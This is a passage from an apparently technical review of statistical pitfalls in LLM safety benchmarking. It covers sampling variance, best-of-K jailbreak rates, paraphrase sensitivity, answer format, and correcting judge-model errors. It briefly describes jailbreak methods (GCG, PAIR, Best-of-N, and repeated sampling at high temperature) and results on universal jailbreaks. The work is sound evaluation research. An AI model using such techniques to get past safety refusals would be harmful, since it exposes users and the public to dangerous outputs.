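If a quarter of the prompts flip between safe and unsafe, the unsafe rate moves by much less than 25 points, because flips in opposite directions mostly cancel. For example, a model that always fails 5 of 100 prompts, fails each of another 10 half the time, and never fails the remaining 85 has an expected unsafe rate of 10%. The standard deviation of its score between runs is $\sqrt{10 \times 0.25}/100$, or 1.6 points. With 25 prompts in the same proportions, it would be 3.2 points.

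Using one response per prompt makes an unsafe rate noisier but doesn't bias it. If a model complies with a prompt 30% of the time, a single response records a failure 30% of the time, which is correct on average. Larsen recommends at least three responses per prompt, and more at high temperatures, because a single response from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority label of all 20 responses for only 92.5% of prompts. That mismatch doesn't show that the unsafe rate is biased, because the rate averages over responses instead of counting majority labels.

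Extra responses also do less than extra prompts. With $K$ responses to each of $n$ prompts, Miller's split of the variance becomes

$$\text{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{K}\right),$$

where $\text{Var}(x)$ is again the variation between prompts and $\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]$ the average randomness within a prompt. In the example with 100 prompts these are 0.065 and 0.025. Ten responses per prompt cut the run-to-run standard deviation from 1.6 points to 0.5, which is useful to a developer who only cares about those 100 prompts. For anyone who wants to generalize to similar prompts, the standard error only falls from 3.0 points to 2.6.

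Conversations can be much noisier than single questions. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for settings with no labeled benchmark, such as a Norwegian public agency choosing a chatbot. An auditor model holds a conversation with the tested model about each of eight scenarios, and a judge grades each transcript from 0 (worst) to 4. The average grade is rescaled to a score from 0 to 100, so a one-grade change on one scenario moves the score by 3.1 points.

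Gautam and colleagues ran every test ten times and measured how far averages of fewer runs fell from the ten-run average. For models with their safety training intact, the typical gap was 8.3 points for one run and 0.9 points for nine. The researchers conclude that ten runs measure the score to within about a point, well below the 5-to-20-point differences they wanted to detect.

The first figure shows the risk of relying on a single run, but the second is less reassuring than it looks, because the nine runs are among the ten they are compared with. However erratic the model is, leaving out one run moves the average by exactly one-ninth of the gap between that run and the ten-run average, and one-ninth of 8.3 is 0.9. If the runs are independent and roughly normally distributed, a ten-run average would typically miss the model's long-run score by about 2.8 points, and two such averages for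 the same model would differ by about 3.9. Ten runs are therefore enough to detect a difference of 20 points, but not to be confident about one of 5.

### One try or the best of many

Research on attacks often uses a more demanding standard of safety, under which a model fails a prompt if any of several tries gets an unsafe response. If each try independently succeeds with probability $p$, the probability of at least one success in $K$ tries is

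$$1 - (1-p)^K.$$

| Chance of failure per try | 10 tries | 50 tries | 392 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 32.4% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 98.1% |
| 10% | 65.1% | 99.5% | nearly 100% |

A best-of-$K$ rate can rank models differently from a one-try rate. For example, model A might always fail the same 10 of 100 prompts and no others, while model B has a 5% chance of failing each prompt on each try. With one try per prompt, the expected failure rate is 10% for A and 5% for B. On a best-of-ten rate, where a prompt counts as failed if any of ten tries fails, A stays at 10% but B rises to about 40%. Both rankings are valid, because the one-try rate describes the risk from people who ask once and the best-of-ten rate includes people who retry.

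In Larsen's tests of small models, 454 of the 3,504 combinations of prompt and model produced at least one fully compliant response. Among those 454, the median expected number of tries before the first such response was only two, so having to retry is not much of an obstacle.

Sampling each prompt more times can also reveal differences between models that a short test misses. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) imitated ordinary benchmark practice with three responses per prompt at temperature 0, then sampled the same prompts repeatedly. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that models with nearly the same results on a shallow test had different failure rates under repeated sampling.

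### A published comparison, examined again

A one-try rate and a best-of-$K$ rate estimate different quantities, so comparing them is a mistake. Chouldechova and colleagues found this mistake in a paper by Huang and colleagues, which compared two methods of getting Llama 2 13B Chat to comply with harmful requests. Huang and colleagues reported a 31% success rate for a method that searched for text to add to each request, and 89% for one that left the request unchanged but varied the model's generation settings.

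The first method had one try per request, using the text from the last of 500 search steps. The second had 392 tries, eight responses under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model then picked the most promising one for the judge. As the table shows, a request with only a 1% chance of success per try would succeed at least once in 392 tries more than 98% of the time, so we can't tell from the 58-point gap which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest it would have been fairer to let the first method use the best of 392 of its 500 intermediate texts.

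They also ran a new experiment to test whether the settings themselves mattered. They collected 49 responses to each of the same 100 requests under each of the 49 settings, this time from both the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. The one-try success rate was about 20% under nearly all the settings, except at the highest temperatures, but the best-of-49 rate rose with temperature.

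Higher temperatures lowered the chance of success on many requests but raised it slightly above zero on others, which is how the best-of-49 rate can rise while the average rate stays flat. Suppose one request in ten starts with a 90% chance of success and the other nine have none. If a higher temperature lowers the first to 72% and raises each of the others to 2%, the average stays at 9%. But a request with a 2% chance succeeds at least once in 49 tries 63% of the time, so the expected best-of-49 rate rises from 10% to about 67%.

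The same problem affects comparisons with a baseline. Chu and colleagues tested 17 attack methods, allowing each about 50 tries per request, but gave the unmodified requests only one. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the success rate was 31% for the unmodified requests, 88% for the best method, and below 60% for most of the others. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the unmodified requests 50 tries at a temperature of 2.0, the rate was 83%. They used a different judge, so the 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable. Some of the 160 requests were also barely harmful (one asked for tips on adult dating apps), which probably raised all these rates. Still, most of the best method's apparent advantage could come from having more tries.

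Best-of-$K$ rates need an especially accurate judge, because the judge's false alarms accumulate along with the model's failures. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe responses, and its errors are independent, a model that never gives an unsafe response will still be marked as failing 63% of prompts when each is tried 100 times. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) collected 100 answers to each of 50 unmodified requests and scored them by several procedures, which gave sharply different success rates. A keyword rule gave 100%, because every request had at least one answer without any of the listed refusal phrases. Some answers may have lacked those phrases only because they were incoherent.

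### The same request in other words

A test designer who writes "Explain how to forge a prescription" could as easily have written "What's the best way to fake a prescription?" In *ReliableEval*, Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025) treat the choice of wording as random. They consider all versions of a test that keep its meaning, assume each is equally likely, and define a model's performance by the mean and variance of its scores across them.

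Nobody can run every version, so they ask how many random versions are enough. A sample $S'$ of $n$ versions counts as reliable if

$$P\big(|\mu_i(S') - \mu_i(S_D)| > \epsilon\big) < \delta,$$

where $S_D$ is the whole space and $\mu_i$ is either the mean or the variance. They suggest $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.1$, which for the mean allows an error of more than one percentage point at most 10% of the time. To find $n$, they run 100 versions on a reference model, treat the result as the truth, and look for the smallest sample that usually comes close enough. A cheap model can serve as the reference. In their tests, Llama 3.1 8B needed at least as many versions as the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, so it gave a safe upper limit.

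Lior and colleagues tested five leading models on three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. Each model's score varied with the wording of the prompts, and the models' ranges often overlapped so much that someone could have chosen a wording to support a preferred ranking. The researchers did not test safety prompts, where a small change in tone might matter more.

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*. They took 370 harmful requests from HarmBench and AdvBench and made four new versions of each: an English paraphrase, made by machine-translating the request into another language and back; a Chinese translation; a mixture of English and Chinese; and an indirect or hypothetical question. Five models answered every version once at temperature 0. The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses, the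 average of the five rates, and the share of requests that drew an unsafe response in at least one version.

| Model | Original | Paraphrase | Chinese | Mixed | Indirect | Average | Any version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 4.3 | 6.2 | 5.8 | 12.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.6 | 7.3 | 13.5 | 7.3 | 8.4 | 8.8 | 16.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9 | 14.3 | 7.8 | 6.5 | 7.3 | 10.2 | 27.8 |
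| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1 | 13.2 | 15.1 | 15.1 | 10.8 | 13.9 | 20.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9 | 13.8 | 20.0 | 19.2 | 6.8 | 15.7 | 25.1 |

GPT-4o has the lowest unsafe rate in every version, so its first place is fairly robust, but the other rankings change with the wording. DeepSeek-V3 is the worst of the five on the original wording and second best on the indirect questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks anywhere from second to fifth. Some of these changes in rank don't mean much, since only four requests out of 370 separate the last three models on the English paraphrases, but a fall in the unsafe rate from 18.9% to 6.8% is hard to dismiss as noise.

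The models rank in the same order on the average over the five versions as on the original wording. Counting a request as failed if the model fails any version of it moves Gemini 2.5 Pro from third place to last, because it tends to fail different requests in different versions. The average corresponds to the one-try rate and the any-version rate to the best-of-$K$ rate, and the choice again depends on whether the reader is worried about ordinary users or persistent ones.

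Rewording the prompts didn't generally make the models less safe. Zhou and colleagues compared each new version with the original for each model, making 20 comparisons. Only six differences remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Five were improvements, and the other was a decline in safety for GPT-4o mini in Chinese. Many of the tests had little power, so they may have missed some real effects.

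The any-version rate cannot fall as versions are added, so it should be compared with the rate from repeating the same wording. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3 the original wording five times at temperature 0. The text differed in 98% of DeepSeek's repeats, but no request went from safe to unsafe. For these two models, at least, the extra failures seem to come from the changes in wording. Larsen did find flips at temperature 0, but the results may not conflict, because Zhou and colleagues used two labels instead of three, ran their judge at temperature 0, and had no copyright category.

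Some models are much more sensitive to wording than others. Across the five versions, the standard deviation of the unsafe rate is 1.0 points for GPT-4o and 4.1 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhou and colleagues stress that the versions aren't a random sample. Three of the four rewordings used the same translation software, and nobody has defined the population of wordings they represent. If the versions were a random sample, estimating the average unsafe rate to within a point with 90% probability would take about three versions for GPT-4o and about 45 for Gemini.

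Rewording can also make a model refuse a harmless prompt that it would otherwise answer. Zhou and colleagues reworded 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, a test of over-refusal (refusing a harmless request because it looks harmful). Depending on the model, between 6% and 18% of the prompts were answered in their original wording but refused in at least one reworded version. The models seem to be generally inconsistent near the boundary between answering and refusing, rather than specifically weak against reworded attacks. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) provides a larger set of about 10,000 borderline prompts built from harmless seeds, with five paraphrases of each.

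Other experiments give a mixed picture of how much paraphrasing matters:

- *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) compared translated prompt templates with paraphrases of them in 44 languages. Paraphrases raised the unsafe rate from 0.2% to 0.3% for Qwen3.5-27B, from 0.4% to 0.5% for GPT-OSS-20B, from 5.1% to 6.1% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 9.3% to 11.2% for Olmo 3.1 32B. The ranking of these four models didn't change.
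- *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of whether models put protection ahead of consequences, found no reliable change in four models on 262 reworded prompts.
- *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) sampled 100 responses per query and compared the original wording with the most harmful rewrite. The share of queries with at least one harmful response rose from 5% to 31% for Phi-4, from 11% to 61% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 17% to 64% for Qwen 2.5 7B.

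The last result is much larger mainly because it combines the best of 100 tries with the worst of several wordings, whereas the other two are closer to averages. Even so, the three models stayed in the same order.

### When a paraphrase asks for something else

Comparing a model's responses to reworded prompts assumes that the rewording doesn't change the request. "Write an email that tricks bank customers into giving up their passwords" is a request for a usable tool. "How do criminals trick bank customers into giving up their passwords?" could be answered with information from a fraud-awareness leaflet. If a model refuses the first and answers the second, the difference may be reasonable.

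*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), a study of over-refusal, uses a scale that makes the distinction less vague. A level 1 rewrite keeps every entity, event and action and changes only the words. A level 2 rewrite may drop one of these elements, and a level 3 rewrite may drop any number of them. Only level 1 is a paraphrase in the sense that *ReliableEval* requires. The second question about bank customers drops the act of writing an email, so it is level 2.

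Zhou and colleagues' judge rated 92% to 94% of the paraphrases, translations and mixtures as keeping the intent of the original request, but only 82.4% of the indirect questions. This could explain some of DeepSeek's 12-point improvement on indirect questions. If the 17.6% that lost their intent were spread evenly over the requests, they would account for about a sixth of DeepSeek's original failures, or 3.3 points. They could account for the whole improvement only if they were heavily concentrated among the requests that DeepSeek had originally failed. The any-version rates are much less affected. When Zhou and colleagues dropped the versions that had lost their intent, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate fell only from 27.8% to 25.9%, and the rates for GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek didn't change.

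The same model judged both intent and safety, which weakens this check. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* uses a stronger procedure. One model rewrote 285 prompts, two others independently compared each rewrite with its original, and the researchers kept only 262. They then read 50 of the rewrites themselves and found no changes in meaning. Automatic measures of textual similarity can't replace this step, because deleting "not" can reverse a prompt's meaning while hardly changing its text.

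### Multiple choice or open answers

A larger change is to ask the model to choose from listed answers instead of responding freely. Gringras (2026) came to this question indirectly in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, whose main study was about scaffolds, which are programs that wrap a model for practical use by, for example, splitting up a task or adding a round of criticism. Gringras registered the study's hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. The study covered six leading models and four benchmarks: BBQ for social bias, TruthfulQA for common misconceptions, a set on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and a combination of XSTest and OR-Bench for the balance between refusing and answering. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, giving 60,112 scored evaluations.

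Two of the scaffolds lowered the pooled rate of safe answers by only 0.8 points each. The third, which splits a question into parts for separate calls to the model, lowered it by 7.3 points. But those calls rarely included the multiple-choice options. When Gringras restored the options for a sample of 200 questions, four of five models recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, and Llama 4 recovered nothing. Some of the apparent loss of safety therefore probably came from changing the form of the question.

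Gringras then tested format directly by giving five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. Gringras did not preregister this experiment but fixed the design before collecting the data. The experiment included two comparison tests unrelated to safety. The table gives the percentage of safe or correct answers.

| Test | Questions | Multiple choice | Open answer | Difference |
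|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 70 | 33.7 | 53.3 | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 30 | 79.3 | 85.0 | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 60 | 94.3 | 99.2 | +4.8 |
| Factual recall about AI | 10 | 77.0 | 76.0 | −1.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 50 | 85.4 | 76.2 | −9.2 |

Measured safety changed by about 5 to 20 points between formats on otherwise identical questions. Gringras had to score the two formats differently, so the differences don't show that models behave more safely when they answer freely. A program read the chosen option in the multiple-choice version, while a judge model graded the open answers with separate instructions for each test. A judge that was lenient about sycophancy would produce the same pattern. The drop on MMLU makes it unlikely that the judge was lenient about everything, but it can't rule out leniency on the safety tests.

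The format also changed the ranking on sycophancy. GPT-5.2 led Claude Opus 4.6 by 57.1% to 42.1% in multiple choice, but Opus led by 75.0% to 60.0% in open answers. With only 70 questions, neither 15-point lead is decisive alone, but the 30-point swing is harder to attribute to chance. On BBQ, the five models ranged from 90.0% to 96.7% in multiple choice and from 97.5% to 100% in open answers, so there was almost no difference to rank them by.

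Here too, a small change in the average can hide many changes in individual answers. On the full 500-question factual-recall test, the scaffold that splits up questions changed the average by only 0.8 points, yet 30.9% of the answers switched between correct and incorrect. On sycophancy, the same scaffold lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points but raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Gringras concludes that developers should test each configuration they plan to deploy rather than rely on a composite score, whose estimated reliability was low and very uncertain.

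The scoring rule mattered as much as the format. Gringras re-scored five exploratory findings, replacing the judge model with a program that looked for typical refusal phrases. The program and the judge model had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.35 on the 11,622 responses to the refusal tests, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two judge models had a kappa of 0.86 on a sample of the same responses.

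One of the five findings held under both scorers. Over-refusal fell under the question-splitting scaffold by 15.3 points with keyword scoring and 13.7 points with the judge. Keyword scoring would have distorted the other four findings. It turned a 3.6-point rise for DeepSeek into a 14.2-point fall, and it put the rate at which information leaked between parts of a scaffold at 39.3% instead of 4.4%. It also showed a 28.6-point drop in agreement where the judge's labels showed none, and separated the models into three types more cleanly than those labels supported. Gringras had used keyword scoring in an earlier version of the paper, contrary to the registered plan.

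## How do a judge model's mistakes distort scores, and can they be corrected?

Gringras's re-scoring showed that changing the judge can create or erase a finding. How far a judge's mistakes move a score depends on two rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of truly unsafe responses that the judge labels unsafe, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of truly safe responses that it labels unsafe.

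Suppose a model's true unsafe rate is $a$. A response can get an unsafe label in two ways. It can be unsafe and caught, with probability $a \times \text{TPR}$, or safe and wrongly flagged, with probability $(1-a) \times \text{FPR}$. The expected score is the sum:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{observed rate}] = \text{TPR} \times a + \text{FPR} \times (1-a).$$

As the true unsafe rate $a$ rises from 0 to 1, the observed rate rises linearly from FPR to TPR. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, the two rates are equal only at $a = 1/3$, where missed violations and false alarms cancel. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the general crossing point, $\text{FPR}/(\text{FPR} + 1 - \text{TPR})$. The judge overstates the unsafe rate below this point and understates it above. Many models have unsafe rates far below a third, so a judge with these error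 rates would make them look less safe than they are.

### The same accuracy can give different scores

Accuracy, the share of all responses a judge labels correctly, is a common summary of a judge but isn't enough for comparing models. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems are each unsafe on exactly half of the prompts, and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet one system has an expected score of 46% and the other 60%. These figures imply a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the first system, against 90% and 30% on the second. The scores differ because most of the judge's mistakes are missed violations on the first system and false alarms on the second.

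The 14-point gap is entirely judge error, and testing more prompts would only make it look more certain.

Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that two judges often mistook a distinctive kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made such mistakes on other models. Errors can also differ between attacks. Some attacks add gibberish to a request, and a judge may mistake the confused answers that result for harmful ones. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* notes that a judge can change the ranking of attacks if its error rates vary between them.

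### Low unsafe rates suffer most

Take two models with true unsafe rates of 2% and 4%, and a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% on both. The observed rates are

$$0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.05 \times 0.98 = 6.7\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.9 \times 0.04 + 0.05 \times 0.96 = 8.4\%.$$

The safer model has half as many violations as the other, but the observed ratio is 0.8. The expected ranking is still right because the judge has the same error rates on both models. However, a test with 80% power and separate prompt sets would need about 3,800 prompts per model to tell the two apart, compared with about 1,140 with a perfect judge, because false alarms add noise and missed violations shrink the gap.

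Even a small difference in the judge's error rates between two models can reverse their ranking. Suppose the false positive rate is 2% on the model with the 4% true rate and 5% on the model with the 2% true rate. The observed rates are then 5.5% and 6.7%, so the less safe model appears safer.

AILuminate divides a system's violation rate by a reference system's, and its designers expect this to cancel much of the judge's bias. Division would cancel the bias completely if the judge only missed violations, because both rates would shrink by the same factor. But false alarms add nearly the same number of percentage points to both rates, which division doesn't cancel. AILuminate's judge leans towards false alarms by design, so its most common kind of error remains in the ratio.

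The effect is to pull every ratio towards 1. With the error rates above and a reference system whose true rate is 4%:

| True unsafe rate | True ratio | Observed ratio | Deserved grade | Grade received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.60 | Excellent | Good |
| 2% | 0.5 | 0.80 | Very Good | Good |
| 8% | 2.0 | 1.40 | Fair | Good |

The distortion is smaller where the reference system gives unsafe responses more often. On indiscriminate weapons, where the reference's observed rate is about 24.4%, the same judge would turn a true ratio of 0.5 into 0.60. AILuminate's actual judge may be more or less accurate than the one in this illustration. But the top grade requires an extremely accurate judge, because if the FPR is above the grade's 0.1% limit, even a system that never gives an unsafe response will on average miss the grade.

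### How much error rates vary

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports unusually detailed error rates for a judge. The leaderboard, from the research organization FAR.AI, measures how well leading models resist jailbreaks, techniques for getting around a model's refusals. The judge counts a jailbreak as successful only if the response complies, stays relevant to the request, and contains enough of the harmful content on a checklist. Five members of FAR.AI's own testing team labelled 600 responses by hand to compare with the judge's verdicts.

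| Harm domain | Safe responses wrongly flagged | Successful jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | 0 of 20 (0%) | 20 of 60 (33.3%) |
| Chemical | 5 of 66 (7.6%) | 8 of 42 (19.0%) |
| Cyber | 0 of 92 (0%) | 5 of 44 (11.4%) |
| Explosives | 1 of 85 (1.2%) | 14 of 52 (26.9%) |
| Radiological and nuclear | 2 of 91 (2.2%) | 11 of 48 (22.9%) |

The judge missed a similar share of successful jailbreaks for the two models with enough of them to measure, 24.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 23.0% for Grok 4.3. Timm and colleagues conclude that judge error doesn't affect their comparisons between models. They couldn't estimate a miss rate for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, because the labelers confirmed no successful jailbreaks among 100 random responses from each. But finding none in those 200 responses is good evidence that the judge wasn't missing many. The leaderboard's gaps are also large. A random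 search found 63 "universal" jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

Comparisons between harm domains are more doubtful. A jailbreak counts as universal if the judge records a success on at least 75% of a domain's requests. In biology the judge missed a third of the successes, so a jailbreak that worked on every request would score 67% on average and fail to qualify. The tests found no universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, though they found some for both models in each of the other four domains. The judge's errors could explain part of this difference, but developers may well have protected biology more strongly. The miss rate must also vary between jailbreaks, since ten passed the threshold in biology on the older Grok 4.3.

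### Are safety judges no better than a coin flip?

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports far worse judges. The researchers took 100 requests from HarmBench and sent them to four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used the plain requests and four attacks:

- *GCG* searches for a string of text that makes the model comply when added to the request.
- *GCG-REINFORCE* does the same but uses a judge's scores to guide the search.
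- *PAIR* has a second model rewrite the request repeatedly.
- *Best-of-N* makes random changes to the characters of the request and tries up to 10,000 times.

A judge called StrongREJECT screened the responses, and people labelled only those it flagged as harmful, using a scale from 1 to 5 on which 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers compared these labels with the verdicts of four other judges: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and LlamaGuard-3.

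Some of the paper's figures conflict. It gives the number of labels as both 6,642 and 6,442, but the researchers' 2,370 labels and the contractors' 4,272 add up to 6,642. It also describes 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%. These percentages are evidently swapped, because 1,437 is 22% of 6,642 and the paper reports fewer responses at higher harm scores. So nearly four in five of the responses that StrongREJECT flagged were harmless according to the human labels.

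To compare judges, the researchers drew 2,746 responses, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses for each combination of model and attack, so random guessing would be right half the time. The judges' average accuracy was 57% in the text and 53% in a figure caption. On plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was 45% accurate for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for Gemma 27B. Accuracy also varied by harm category, and even more by individual request. A different threshold for calling a response harmful wouldn't have helped much. On Llama's responses, the chance that JailJudge scored a random harmful response higher than a random harmless one ranged from 48% to 64%, depending on the attack.

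The title overstates what the labels can establish, because screening removed the easy cases. Imagine 1,000 responses, of which 900 are plain refusals that any judge would label correctly. StrongREJECT flags the other 100, of which 22 are harmful. A second judge that tosses a coin for each of those 100 will be right on about 950 of the 1,000 responses, or 95%. Earlier reports of high agreement with humans and the near-chance results here could therefore both be correct. Because of the screening, the study also has no data on harmful responses that StrongREJECT missed, so we can't estimate a TPR or FPR for ordinary use from it.

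A judge that is highly accurate on easy refusals can still distort the score. In the same example, the coin-tossing judge flags about 50 responses when only 22 are harmful, so the measured unsafe rate is about 5% instead of 2.2%.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects attack success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged responses that are really harmful. In the paper's leading example, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before this correction and the lowest after it. That is plausible because the attack makes thousands of attempts, and the judge could wrongly flag any of them. For a rate measured with one try per prompt, the observed rate times precision equals $\text{TPR} \times a$, where $a$ is the true success rate and $\text{TPR}$ is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags. The corrected rate is therefore a lower bound on the true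 rate, because the correction removes false alarms without adding back the harm that the judge missed.

Precision also depends on how common unsafe responses are, so researchers can't apply a precision measured on one model to another. The judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% has a precision of 27% when 2% of responses are unsafe and 89% when 30% are. For attacks with many tries, the paper's more practical suggestion is to collect several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first.

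Adding more judges may not help either. On several requests, the four judges agreed almost unanimously but were mostly wrong by the human labels. The researchers also released a set of the 41 requests that were easiest to judge. Average accuracy on this set was 70%, but it would probably be somewhat lower on new responses because the researchers chose the requests using the same human labels.

### Correcting the score with human labels

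If the two error rates are known, solving the first formula for $a$ removes the bias:

$$\hat a = \frac{\hat p - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}},$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed rate. An observed 8.4% becomes $(0.084 - 0.05)/0.85 = 4\%$, the true rate in the example above. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. It can give impossible answers, such as −1.2% for an observed rate of 4%, which analysts then round up to zero.

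In practice, someone has to estimate the error rates by having people label some of the responses. The uncertainty in those estimates carries over to the corrected score. Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance as

$$\text{Var}(\hat a) = \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-a)^2\,\dfrac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{m_0} + a^2\,\dfrac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{m_1}}{(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of responses that only the judge labelled, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers that people labelled safe and unsafe. The denominator makes the correction very unstable for a poor judge. If the TPR is 60% and the FPR is 40%, the variance is 25 times the numerator.

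A newer method, prediction-powered inference, skips the error rates. It measures how much the judge overcounts on the human-labelled responses and subtracts that from the score:

$$\hat a_{\text{PPI}} = \hat p - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(J_j - H_j).$$

Here $J_j$ and $H_j$ are the judge's and the human's labels for response $j$, with 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe, and $m$ is the number of human-labelled responses. If the judge flags 17 of 200 responses and people flag 8, the judge overcounts by 4.5 points, and an observed rate of 8.4% becomes 3.9%. A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human-labelled rate and adjusts it using the judge's labels:

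$$\hat a_{\text{PPI++}} = \bar H + \lambda(\hat p - \bar J),$$

where $\bar H$ and $\bar J$ are the human's and the judge's unsafe rates on the human-labelled responses. The weight $\lambda$ is chosen to minimize the variance. A weight of 1 gives the simpler method, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge.

The table compares these methods for a model with a true unsafe rate of 4%. The judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% and labels 1,000 responses. People and the judge both label another 200 random responses from the same model.

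| Method | Expected score | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, uncorrected | 8.4% | 0.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | about 4% | 2.1 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 4% | 1.8 |
| PPI++ with the best weight | 4% | 1.2 |
| The 200 human labels alone | 4% | 1.4 |

The uncorrected score looks the most precise but is off by a factor of two. Two of the three corrections are less precise than using the human labels alone. With PPI++, the judge's 1,000 labels add only about as much precision as 86 more human labels would.

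Lee and colleagues worked out when the Rogan-Gladen correction is better than human labels alone, assuming an unlimited supply of judge labels. Their condition requires a judge that is equally accurate on safe and unsafe responses to be about 97% accurate if the true rate is 4%, and just over 99% accurate if it is 1%. None of the seven judges they checked on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot responses, met the condition, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. Both benchmarks measure answer quality, with rates nearer 50%, where the condition is easiest to meet, so correcting safety scores near zero requires a much more accurate judge.

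Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction whenever the judge is imperfect, and that the variance of PPI++ is no larger than that of prediction-powered inference. They tested the methods on three pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, using human labels for a tenth of the responses. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan-Gladen. In some cases, the uncorrected intervals missed the true value in all 1,000 random splits of the data.

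Prediction-powered inference assumes that the human-labelled responses are a random sample of the responses being scored. Researchers often label equal numbers of safe and unsafe responses instead, so that they have enough violations to study. On such a set, the judge in the example would undercount violations by 2.5 points, and the method would wrongly raise the 8.4% estimate to 10.9%. Rogan-Gladen would still give about 4%, because the TPR and FPR don't depend on the mix of safe and unsafe responses. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason, but it requires the judge to make the same kinds of mistakes on the labelled responses as on the ones being scored.

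Some users of a safety score only need to know whether the true rate is below a limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) designed a test for this in *Noisy but Valid*. The test converts the limit into the rate the judge would be expected to report for a model at that limit, then lowers it to allow for uncertainty in both the score and the judge's error rates. Suppose the limit is 10% and the chance of passing a model at the limit should be 5%. With the judge and sample sizes above, the judge would be expected to report 13.5% for a model at the limit, and the test would pass only models with a reported rate below 10.3%, which corresponds to a true rate of about 6%. If the judge's error rates were known exactly, a true rate of about 8% would be low enough to pass.

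For a limit of 1%, the passing score would be about 3%. That is below the judge's false positive rate, so a model that never gave an unsafe response would usually fail.

### Why each model and category needs its own labels

Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that correcting every model's score with the same estimate of the judge's error rates can be worse than no correction, although it saves on expensive human labels. With shared error rates, the corrected difference between two models is the observed difference divided by TPR − FPR, which magnifies any false difference the judge has created. In the example from Chouldechova and colleagues, TPR − FPR is 0.6 for both systems, so the false 14-point gap would become 23 points.

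Fiedler found the same problem in real data, using MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning with known answers. In biology, Gemma 3 12B was really 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers. TPR − FPR, with "correct" in place of "unsafe", was only 0.09 for Gemma but 0.38 for Qwen. The estimates of Gemma's lead were:

| Method | Estimated lead (points) | 95% interval |
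|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Only PPI++ put the right model ahead with any confidence, and its interval still missed the true lead. Fiedler recommends reporting TPR − FPR for each model and the difference between models, with confidence intervals for both. In biology, these checks would have clearly signalled a problem. In mathematics, they looked fairly good because the judge's quality didn't differ significantly between the models, but the shared correction still turned a true gap of +0.3 points into −8.9. Finding no significant difference in a small labelled sample therefore doesn't show that sharing a correction between models is safe.

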